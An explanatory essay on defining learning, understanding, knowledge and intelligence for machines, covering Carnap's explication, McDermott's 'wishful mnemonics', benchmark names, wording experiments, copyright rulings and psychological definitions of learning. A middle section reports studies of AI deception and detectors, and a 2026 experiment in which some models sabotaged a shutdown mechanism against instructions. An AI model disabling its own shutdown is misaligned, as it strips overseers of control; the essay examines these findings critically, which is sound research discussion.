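# Learning, understanding, knowledge and intelligence: can these words be defined for machines?

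## What was borrowed, and what a usable definition must do

The words "learning", "understanding", "knowledge" and "intelligence" describe things that people, and to some extent other animals, do or have. Researchers, companies and journalists also apply them to computer systems, which makes them borrowed terms. In a typical case, a journalist reports that an AI model "has learned to understand contracts". The sentence is easy to read but hard to check, because the journalist could be referring to any of several quite different facts.

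"Has learned" may mean that a developer permanently changed the model by training it on thousands of contracts. It may also mean that the model's answers about a fourth lease improved after a user pasted three annotated leases into the conversation, with no change to the model itself. "Understand" is even less precise. It may mean that the model answered 90% of a fixed list of questions correctly, or that something inside it tracks which party owes what to whom. A reader might even take it to mean that the model grasps an obligation as a tenant who has had to find the rent does. "The model" can also refer to different things. Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, argue that a precise question has the form "Does S understand T?", with both the system S and the target T specified. S could be language models as a class, one particular trained model, that model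 with access to the internet, or the model and the person instructing it together. T could be the vocabulary of English leases or the law that courts apply to them.

Most words have several related senses, and usually this does no harm. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, find that many AI terms carry both a narrow technical sense and a broad human one. In technical work, "reasoning" can mean only that a model produces intermediate text before its final answer, while a newspaper reader will probably think of a person working through a problem.

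### How a language model works

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the sum. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the count of such adjustable numbers in the millions, if not trillions. A program sets the weights during training. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The examples are the training data. Developers hold back other examples as test data, to see how the network does on cases that played no part in setting its weights.

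A language model is a neural network trained to predict text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The tenant shall pay the", the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, presumably a high one for "rent". To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers often train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and many products connect it to a search engine or other software.

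The prompt is the text a user supplies, including any instructions and examples. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights no longer change, so a prompt affects its output but not its weights. Researchers compare models by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule.

This vocabulary also borrows words, such as "neural" and "training", and switching to purely mechanical language does not fully solve the problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that machine metaphors bring in new assumptions just as human ones do. For instance, "It predicts the next token" describes the output accurately but doesn't specify what kind of computation produces the prediction.

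### Where the borrowing began

The field borrowed these words at its founding. In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed a two-month, ten-man study for the following summer (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, 1955). The study would be based on the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped for machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves.

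The conjecture is about what a precise description would make possible, but the proposal gives hardly any such description. The four proposers do suggest that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by some injected randomness, which intuition has to guide. They call this idea "clearly incomplete". The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that calling the claim a "conjecture" spared them from having to support it or define its terms. That seems a little hard on a funding proposal, since research often starts from an unproved assumption. But the lack of definitions had consequences. According to Nguyen, each research programme came to judge progress by its own standard, and the meaning of "intelligence" shifted as machines succeeded at tasks that had once seemed to require it.

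Five years before the proposal, the British mathematician Alan Turing had tried to do without definitions. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?" Turing refused to answer it by looking at how people commonly use "machine" and "think", because that would amount to something like a Gallup poll. He replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

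Turing saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so play the game badly. He called this objection to the exchange "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. On his account, then, a good performance would be much stronger evidence than a bad one about whether a machine thinks.

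### Three kinds of definition

A dictionary definition reports how people use a word. Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the Cambridge Dictionary, whose entry for intelligence begins "the ability to understand and learn well". That is enough for someone learning English, but it is circular when applied to a machine, because "understand" and "learn" are also borrowed terms and no clearer than "intelligence". In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa reports that the field has no consensus on what it would even mean for something to understand.

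An operational definition says which procedure or measurement decides whether a word applies. The standard example comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that the concept of length involves nothing beyond the operations used to measure it, and that in general a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He had practical reasons for this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, all the known gauges broke down, and he had to establish new measures to find out what the pressures were.

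Taken strictly, Bridgman's view has the awkward consequence that the distance to a goalpost and the distance to the Moon are different concepts, because we measure one with a ruler and the other by timing light. He accepted a single name for both only where the two procedures give the same numbers, within experimental error, on things that both can measure.

The psychologist Edwin Boring defined human intelligence in this spirit, as what the intelligence tests test. An operational definition of "understands contracts" might be that a model correctly answers at least 90% of the questions on a certain benchmark. Anybody can check whether a model meets that definition. But a second benchmark would define a second concept until someone showed that the two agree, and an exam that measures understanding in law students may measure something else in a machine. Most philosophers now consider Bridgman's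 doctrine too extreme as a general theory of meaning, but a definition of this kind can still be useful for a limited purpose.

An explication replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the method in 1950, in a book on probability. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides it into two steps. The first is to make clear which use of the word is at issue, with the help of cases where it plainly applies and cases where it plainly does not. The second is to introduce the new concept, with explicit rules for its use. Carnap's example is "fish", an everyday word that once covered whales. Biologists replaced the everyday concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, which Carnap called *piscis* and which means roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. Fishmongers were not wrong to use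 the old concept, which suited their trade just as the new one suited biology. Carnap held that an explication is never simply right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory, because the concept it replaces is inexact.

Carnap's work on "probability" gives a good reason not to rush the clarifying step. Scholars had long criticised one another's definitions of the word. Carnap found that some meant how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, while others meant how often something happens in the long run. No single definition could cover both. Nguyen similarly argues that people who admire current AI systems and people who dismiss them are often looking at different facets of "intelligence", such as performance or efficiency, and that separate words for these facets would make their disputes easier to untangle.

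Carnap named four criteria for a good explication, all of them matters of degree. The first is similarity to the old concept. People should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, although Carnap permits considerable differences. Joseph Chen imagines someone who defines intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence. Frasca-Spada's *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* recounts a real and more debatable case from 1979, when John McCarthy proposed new definitions of mental terms on which even a thermostat can have beliefs. McCarthy had practical reasons for talking this way, but his definitions give up much of what people normally associate with a believer.

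The second criterion, exactness, requires the rules for the new concept to be explicit enough to connect it with other scientific concepts. Joseph Chen adds that in comparisons between people and machines, the words in the definition should mean the same thing for both. "Arithmetic calculation" meets this requirement, but "memory" does not, because one can install more memory in a computer but not in a person.

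The third criterion is fruitfulness, which means that the concept helps researchers state general laws. Temperature, which replaced "warm" and "cold" in physics, appears in many such laws. Carnap also recalled that researchers had defined some psychological concepts by describing tests exactly, then discarded them because they never found laws connecting the scores with anything else. Anyone who builds a benchmark runs the same risk. The last criterion, simplicity, matters least and is mainly for choosing between concepts that do about equally well on the other three.

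The 90% definition of "understands contracts" is exact and simple by these standards. Its similarity to the everyday concept depends on whether the models that pass can also cope with an oddly drafted clause or a missing page, as a person who understands contracts usually can. Its fruitfulness depends on whether the score predicts anything outside the benchmark, such as the number of errors in a law firm's files. The same four criteria can be used to judge any proposed definition of learning, understanding, knowledge or intelligence in machines.

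The philosopher Peter Strawson thought the whole method was a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he objected that to replace a concept is "to change the subject" and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary words are vague, and disappear once the words are more precise. Who is right probably depends on why someone asks whether a model understands. A law firm deciding whether to let a model review leases loses little by replacing "understand" with a measured error rate. Someone who wonders whether there is any comprehension behind the model's text learns nothing from that error rate, so Strawson's objection is fair in that case. The similarity criterion gives some protection against changing the subject in this way.

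### Having a capacity and passing a test for it

When a model passes a test, the person who reports the result may be making either of two claims. One is that passing constitutes the capacity: understanding contracts just is answering such questions well. The other is that passing is evidence for the capacity, and makes it more likely without guaranteeing it. Huili Chen and colleagues bring out the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula

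d = ½ × g × t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. For a fall of two seconds it returns about 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than stored observations of real falls. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%.

Two scientists can agree on all of this and still disagree about which program better understands falling objects. "Dr Benchmark" holds that the score at least partly constitutes understanding, and chooses LOOK-UP. "Dr Decode" regards the score as indirect evidence and chooses EQUATION, because the formula expresses how distance depends on time, which the table at best implies. Running the same test again will not resolve their disagreement. Dr Benchmark could ask for a different test, with times missing from the table, but would then have to explain why that test is the one that counts.

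Anyone who accepts Bridgman's strict view has to agree with Dr Benchmark. If a concept is nothing more than the procedure for testing it, any system that passes the test has the capacity. Many common complaints about benchmarks only make sense if this is false. A critic who points out that a model's training data included the test questions is treating the score as evidence of the capacity, and giving a reason to discount it.

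Evidence can also lose its force over time. Bender grants that in 1950 convincing open-ended conversation by a computer would have seemed a very good proxy for thinking. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to keep up a conversation, some of which turned the user's statements into questions. In Bender's view, it was then apparent that Turing's game requires only the ability to simulate conversation. But ELIZA's best-known version played a psychotherapist, a role that requires very little knowledge of the world, so the program weakens the case for casual chat as evidence more than the case for the searching interrogation Turing had in mind.

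Researchers respond to borrowed terms in three main ways. Some would drop them. Bender declines to define "artificial intelligence", and a 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* recommended editing human-like language out of papers about AI. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites the editorial, then argues against the stronger forms of this view. Others apply the terms literally. According to Nguyen, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton believes that today's large language models are intelligent and understand language in the same way humans do. Others redefine the terms. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) ties understanding to an internal model that tracks relevant relations in the target and that the system can use to make predictions.

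## How loose names affect claims, readers and courts

People usually see a borrowed term such as "understanding" in the name of a program or test long before anyone defines it. This causes problems when they mistake the name for a finding that the program understands or that the test measures understanding.

### From a label to a claim

The AI researcher Drew McDermott gave the classic account of how loose names mislead in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Suppose a programmer writes a program that answers questions in English and names its main loop UNDERSTAND. The computer would run the loop the same way under any other name. But the programmer, and everyone who later reads the code or a paper about it, now has a name for the loop that presupposes what the project was meant to find out. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they misled the programmer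 most of all. He suggested renaming the loop G0034, a meaningless label, and then trying to convince oneself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding. In a short appreciation with the same title, Paine (2009) reports that McDermott admitted to making this sort of mistake too.

A name becomes more persuasive once the program does something impressive. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 1967 doctoral thesis about a program that supposedly "understood" both drawings and English. A user drew shapes on a screen with a light pen and typed questions, such as whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. The program did well in the student's own demonstration. A member of the examining committee, who later wrote the article, then asked to try it and repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. Herbert Simon, who had supervised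 the work, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users".

Simon had a point, since research prototypes often break when strangers use them. His reply would be a good defence if the claim were only that the program could answer some questions about simple figures. But a person who understands a drawing can usually cope with an awkward question about it, so the reply is a poor defence of the word "understood".

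The same article describes a box that a graduate student, Robert Dupchak, built around 1964 to play a guessing game with pennies. The box only stored its opponent's past moves and played as if their patterns would repeat, but it consistently beat the people around him, who concluded that it must be very intelligent. Anyone who knew how it worked could beat it. People could predict where the box would fail from an accurate description of it, but not from the word "intelligent".

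Today the borrowed term appears more often in the name of a test. The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, released in 2018, averages scores from nine tasks. One task is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and another is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Models improved so fast that a harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019, and newer models soon came close to the maximum score on that too, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. In January 2021 a Microsoft model scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, where the human comparison score was 89.8. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, published that year, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived McDermott's argument and cited press reports that the model had outperformed humans at understanding natural language.

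Small steps can lead to that headline without anyone getting a number wrong. Researchers name a set of tasks after a capacity, a model gets a high score, and a journalist reports the score under the name of the capacity. After McDermott's renaming, the journalist would have reported that a model scored half a point higher than a group of people on eight G0034 tasks. Readers would then have had to ask what the tasks were and whether they had what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that they measure the capacity in question.

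Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described several versions of this habit in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). One is to coin a technical term whose everyday meaning suggests something nobody has shown, as when researchers call a question-answering task "reading comprehension". Another is to give an established technical term a second meaning. "Deconvolution" used to mean reversing a mathematical operation, until deep-learning researchers began using it for a different operation that doesn't reverse anything. That probably confuses specialists more than the public. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise the phrase "dermatologist-level" for a program that classified images of skin cancer. The program did well on test images of the same kind as its training images, but a dermatologist has to deal with whatever condition a patient has.

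### One word, several measurements

A shared word can also hide that two research groups are measuring different things. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examine studies of what they call anthropomorphic misalignment, which is dangerous AI behaviour that researchers describe in human terms, such as deception, scheming or self-preservation. One benchmark for "situational awareness" consists entirely of tasks that a model carries out on a Linux system, while another consists largely of questions. A model might do well on one and badly on the other, so whether a reader concludes that it "has situational awareness" could depend on which paper they read.

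Even when everyone agrees on the word, the measurement may be unreliable. Many of these studies use a second language model to judge the first one's answers. Gupta and colleagues rejudged existing answers, changing only details of the judging such as which model did it and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. The share of "misaligned" answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are odd but harmless, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A rate of about 5% in another experiment is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data has given a model a bad character.

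Studies of deception have similar problems. DeceptionBench, a benchmark, reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell a lie from the truth. They also tested two deception detectors, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on texts that included sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers in a game and lines recited by an actor. Such texts can be false without being dishonest, but the detectors often flagged them. The detectors probably respond in part to falsehood, or to the general features of a deceptive scene, and not only to an intention to mislead.

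Gupta and colleagues think researchers can reasonably start by asking whether a model deceives, so long as they then define deception in measurable terms. They mainly object that "deception" and "self-preservation" seem to explain why a model does something, when many studies show only what it does. To show why, researchers would have to change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations.

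One objection is that this standard is dangerous, because people have used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. The reply is that weak evidence can already justify monitoring, incident reports and outside evaluation, but researchers should still describe it as weak. This reply seems right, although researchers may find it hard to follow because frightening words get more attention than careful descriptions.

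### The renaming test on a 2026 claim

A case that Gupta and colleagues discuss suits McDermott's test well. In a study published in 2026, Schlatter and colleagues gave models tasks on a computer that also had a mechanism for shutting the models down. Some models sabotaged the mechanism, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Gupta and colleagues treat this finding as a claim about self-preservation.

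Suppose a newspaper had reported instead that the models "show G0034". Readers who looked up the term would learn that, in this set-up, some models disabled a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to leave it alone. That result is still striking, but the description doesn't include a motive. "Self-preservation" implies that the model acted in order to keep running. We would expect the same behaviour from a model that training had pushed hard towards finishing its tasks, or from one that prioritised the wrong instruction when its instructions conflicted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the behaviour in 2025 and traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task.

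On this evidence, the claim therefore fails the test as an account of motive, but it is still useful as a warning. A company whose software agent disables its own off switch has a problem whatever the reason. The reason matters for the repair, because a clearer instruction might be enough if the cause is ambiguity but would offer little protection against a model that was trying to survive. The investigation's finding also covers "much of it", not all of it, so it weakens the self-preservation reading without refuting it.

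### The case against refusing the words

A sceptic can use the renaming test unfairly. If we rename a child's "understanding" G0034 and report only exam marks, the child does not seem to understand much either. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a chapter by Yannik Keller and Thomas Eisenmann, argues that people who refuse to use human words for language models often make one of two mistakes.

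A simple training objective does not imply that the processing inside the model is simple. Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Similarly, a network trained only to predict the next token may develop complicated ways of doing so. Researchers who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, found that it worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The argument is sound, but it does not establish which other processes a given model has developed, or whether any of them amounts to understanding.

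The other mistake is to treat a capacity as all or nothing. Psychologists call the ability to track what other people believe "theory of mind". In one test, a person finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and the right answer is that the person will expect chocolate. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, passed tests like this one but often failed after the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the details, for instance by making the bag transparent. Ullman concluded that such models probably do not have theory of mind.

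Keller and Eisenmann object that abilities like theory of mind come in degrees, and vary among people too. They cite later work in which many of the errors disappeared once the prompt explained what a transparent bag implies. If so, the models had more trouble understanding transparent bags than reasoning about beliefs. But if a model can have theory of mind in part, saying that it has the ability is as uninformative as saying that it lacks it.

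Replacement words have problems too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact. The word suggests that the model perceives things and has temporarily lost touch with reality. Critics have proposed "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit" instead, but these are also metaphors. "Bullshit", for instance, suggests a speaker who doesn't care about the truth. Comparing a model to a library avoids any reference to minds and reminds readers how much the model depends on what people have written. But this comparison can also mislead, because a library does not rearrange its books into new sentences.

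### Whether wording changes what readers think

Critics of describing AI in human terms usually assume that it makes the public overestimate AI. Researchers have tested this by changing only the description of a system. The results are mixed, partly because the experiments vary different aspects of the description.

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked 397 people, most of them in Britain, about one of ten terms each, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model", and gave no further information. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 18% of the variation in how capable it seemed. People also ascribed more human-like traits, such as having intentions, to "artificial intelligence" than to most of the other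 terms. But when they rated the system against a human on thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the comparison led people to group all the terms together as "not a human".

In their second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. A human manager, or a system given one of six names, either assigned him a maintenance job or rated his performance from recordings of his phone calls. Overall, readers trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" and thought its decisions fairer, although a longer questionnaire about the fairness of the procedure showed no effect. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings of the six names for judging staff but the least favourable for assigning work.

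Langer and colleagues also found that studies of trust could reach different conclusions merely because they used different names for the system. An earlier study had reported no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager in assigning work. Their experiment gave the same result when the system was called a "robot" or a "computer program", but people trusted it significantly less than the manager when it was called "artificial intelligence" or an "algorithm".

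Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, looked at human-like phrasing more broadly, including verbs such as "knows", "decides" and "tells". They showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products. In each pair, they described one product in human-like language and the other without it, choosing at random which was which. Asked which product they would sooner trust for their own use, people picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%), a gap that chance could easily produce. One weakness is that everyone had to choose a product, and some participants explained that they had picked the less bad option. Still, the null result is unlikely to reflect the researchers' hopes, since one of them, Bender, is a prominent critic of human-like language about AI.

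The pooled data show a small preference for words that present the product as a thinker. This preference came from the first of two rounds, in which those words described recommender systems and personal assistants. In the second round, Inie and colleagues used them to describe tutoring and shopping products, and the preference almost disappeared. It may have depended more on the products than on the words.

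Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Their American participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in a human-like or a plain version. For example, people given the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the plain version read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is to blame for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The final sample was 815 people, after the researchers excluded those who did badly on a reading test.

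The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data and can therefore provide evidence that there is no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no difference" on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the last. The 97 people who read about dangers had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society afterwards and less confidence in safety testing. One session was evidently long enough to change some opinions, but the change came from what the articles said about AI rather than from human-like verbs. Hou and colleagues did not ask readers whether a model thinks or understands, so the human-like version may still have changed their views on that.

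In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Allison Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 people to watch a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models have each of forty capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, and the others 2.40. The difference remained when the researchers left out the capacities that the companion video had mentioned. However, the companion group trusted the models' output less than the tool group did.

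Nine months later, a second experiment with 604 people confirmed the effect on perceived capacities. It also found that the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers, which may be the most useful result of the two experiments. But the videos differed in their whole message, so the results don't show that changing a few verbs would have the same effects.

A label therefore seems to matter most when people have little other information, while human-like verbs in a long article make little immediate difference to opinions on jobs or risks. Repeated exposure over years could have a larger effect, which single-session experiments would miss. The evidence on blame conflicts. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI system as an agent rather than an instrument changes how people divide responsibility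 for harm between the system and its creators. Hou and colleagues found that wording had no such effect on answers to their own questions about responsibility.

### Learning as an argument in court

The choice of verb matters more to lawyers than to most readers. US copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work. "The company copied whole books to build a product" and "the model learned from books" can describe the same events, but the second sounds much more innocent.

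In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use. He compared it to people reading books, remembering them and drawing on them in their own writing, without paying again each time. He thought the authors' worry about competing books was no better than a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the permanent library Anthropic had built from pirated copies.

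Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court in California, rejected the comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He reasoned that teaching children to write is not remotely like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. He still ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market.

The US Copyright Office had already criticised the comparison between AI training and human learning in a pre-publication report released in May 2025. It argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training involves exact copies and produces a model that can generate text at superhuman speed and scale. The Office added that learning does not excuse all copying by people either. A student may not copy every book in a library just because the purpose is education. This second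 objection is stronger because it would hold even if models learned exactly as people do.

If one replaces "learning" with "using copies of books to adjust weights" in Alsup's ruling, his comparison with schoolchildren no longer applies. His finding that the training was highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books themselves, still stands. Chhabria reached the same finding without the comparison. The comparison probably mattered more to the question of market harm, on which the two judges disagreed.

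Neither ruling binds other judges. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books rather than go to trial and possibly an appeal. Chhabria's ruling left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

### A new name for an old definition

The law firm Arnold & Porter reports in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged. The two terms are therefore legally interchangeable, and the new one trivially passes McDermott's test because no legal rule depends on it.

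AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that would far surpass people at nearly everything, but a "Super Intelligence" tool in an agency's notice could be a program that sorts forms. In Langer and colleagues' first experiment, changing only the noun used for a system changed how capable it seemed, so some readers of such a notice will probably expect the tool to do much more than it does.

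## Definitions of learning in psychology and machine learning

Psychologists have no agreed definition of "learning", so the judges who disagreed about whether training a model resembles teaching a child could not have settled the matter by looking the word up. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, point out that attempts to define it have been abandoned in several handbooks on the subject. They also cite a survey that lists more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science.

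Dictionaries usually define learning as the acquisition of knowledge or skills. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for assessing how close AI systems come to human versatility, similarly defines it as the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience, study or instruction. Like the dictionary entry for intelligence, these definitions rely on another term that needs defining, in this case "knowledge". Psychologists who want a testable definition have mostly based it on what an animal does or what changes inside it.

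### A change in behaviour or a change inside

The simplest definition of learning in psychology is a change in behaviour that results from experience. Psychologists call this a functional definition because it treats behaviour as a function of experience, much as the distance an object falls is a function of time. An observer can apply it without knowing what happens inside the animal.

The definition covers too much, though. A loud bang makes a person jump, which is a change in behaviour that results from an experience, but the person hasn't learned anything by jumping. The definition also seems to leave out some learning, as an experiment published in 1930 by the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik suggests. *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes the experiment. Three groups of rats ran a difficult maze every day. One group always found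 food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on.

From day 11, the third group quickly caught up with the rats that had always found food, and then made even fewer wrong turns. If reward were necessary for learning, these rats would have begun to improve only on day 11, at about the pace of the first group in its early days. They had apparently learned the maze during the first ten days, although their behaviour improved only slightly in that time. Tolman called this latent learning. He thought reward affects whether an animal shows what it has learned more than whether it learns.

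Many psychologists therefore prefer a mechanistic definition, in which learning is a lasting change in the organism that is caused by experience and may or may not show in behaviour. This definition includes the rats, and it excludes the jump as long as the bang has no lasting effect. But researchers can rarely observe the change directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour, which is unreliable because learning, by this definition, may not show there.

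Two recent experiments show how uncertain such inferences are. *Slow or sudden* describes mice that had to respond to one tone to get water and ignore another. Some trials offered no water, and early in training the mice told the tones apart better in those trials, which suggests that they already knew more than they showed when water was available. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reports a similar improvement when people did a comparable task without rewards. It concludes that removing the rewards made people less inclined to respond in general, rather than revealing hidden knowledge. The mice may still have had hidden knowledge, but the same change in behaviour can have another explanation.

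In a neural network, developers can observe the inner change directly by comparing every weight before and after training. But adding random noise to the weights also changes a network permanently, and nobody would call that learning. A mechanistic definition for networks therefore has to specify which changes count, and it is hard to see how to do so without mentioning what the network can do afterwards.

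### Regularities in the environment

In 2013 the psychologists Jan De Houwer, Dermot Barnes-Holmes and Agnes Moors proposed a more careful functional definition of learning as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. Anyone who applies this definition has to identify a change in behaviour, a regularity and a causal link between them.

They count any observable response as behaviour, including lever presses, salivation and electrical activity in the brain. The organism's physical make-up is not behaviour, because it isn't a response to anything. If we carry this over to a neural network, the activity that an input produces would be behaviour, but the weights would not.

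A regularity is anything beyond a single stimulus or action at one moment. It may be a sound that repeats, a light that comes before food or a lever press that brings water. Two things that occur together a single time also qualify, so a child can learn from touching a hot stove once. A bang on its own does not qualify, so the definition excludes jumping at one. A bang always happens somewhere, but a change in behavior counts as learning only if the combination of bang and place causes it. If people jump at a bang wherever they are, the combination makes no difference to the jump. But when someone avoids a street for months after hearing a bang there, the combination probably explains the avoidance, and "learning" seems the right word for it.

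The causal link requires only that the behaviour depends on the regularity, whatever the mechanism and even if the effect is delayed. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing the regularity and keeping everything else the same. For example, newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and this reflex later disappears. The baby has learned if the reflex disappears because people have touched its palm many times, but not if it disappears because the brain matures on a genetic schedule. In principle, a researcher could find out which explanation is right by varying how often babies' palms are touched.

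The definition also lets researchers classify learning without guessing at mechanisms. Habituation is a weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus. Classical conditioning is a change caused by a relation between stimuli, as when a dog salivates at a light that usually precedes food. Operant conditioning is a change caused by a relation between an action and what follows it. None of these changes has to be an improvement. A person who becomes afraid of all dogs after one bite has learned something, even if the fear only makes life harder.

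Latent learning is less of a problem for this definition than for the simple one, because a regularity on day 1 may affect behaviour on day 11. But an observer still cannot say that a rat has learned until its behaviour changes. If a researcher had removed one of Tolman's rats on the tenth day, we could credit it on the functional account only with the small improvement it had already shown, whereas on the mechanistic account it had learned the maze but never had a reason to show it.

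Lövdén and colleagues consider this a serious defect, which they call the "behavioral silence" problem. In their view, the functional definition equates learning with a change in behaviour, which is only evidence of learning. Under their own definition, which combines both approaches, a system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties in a way that alters both what it could do and how it reacts to that information. For example, someone who learned from reading that Paris is the capital of France will react differently when they read it again.

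This definition gives a more natural answer for the rat that leaves on day 10, but what the rat could do is harder to measure than what it did. De Houwer and his colleagues made the opposite trade-off, and a laboratory that needs to decide whether an intervention worked has good reason to use their definition.

### Extending the definition to genes, machines and groups

The 2013 definition applies to organisms. In 2022 De Houwer and Sean Hughes extended it to any system that an observer can describe as moving between states. As Johansson explains in *Machine Psychology* (2024), they replaced "response" with "state transition", such as a robot's change from driving forward to turning left. A state transition is behaviour if it depends on a stimulus, such as an obstacle in front of the robot. The system has learned if regularities in its environment have changed how its transitions depend on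 stimuli.

The Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* gives examples of what a broader definition could count as learning. A maize plant may cope better with drought because dehydration has changed how its genes respond. A school of fish may come to avoid a shipwreck because the fish in front have repeatedly met sharks there. The fish at the back only follow the others, so the school can learn about the wreck although many of its members have not. The distinction between a system and its parts also matters for AI products. A company's support chatbot may answer better each month because staff keep adding pages to the database it searches. The chatbot and database together have changed, but the language model inside may be the same.

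De Houwer also stresses that reacting to the environment is different from learning. A robot that turns whenever it meets a wall is only reacting. It would be learning if repeated collisions changed how it responds to walls.

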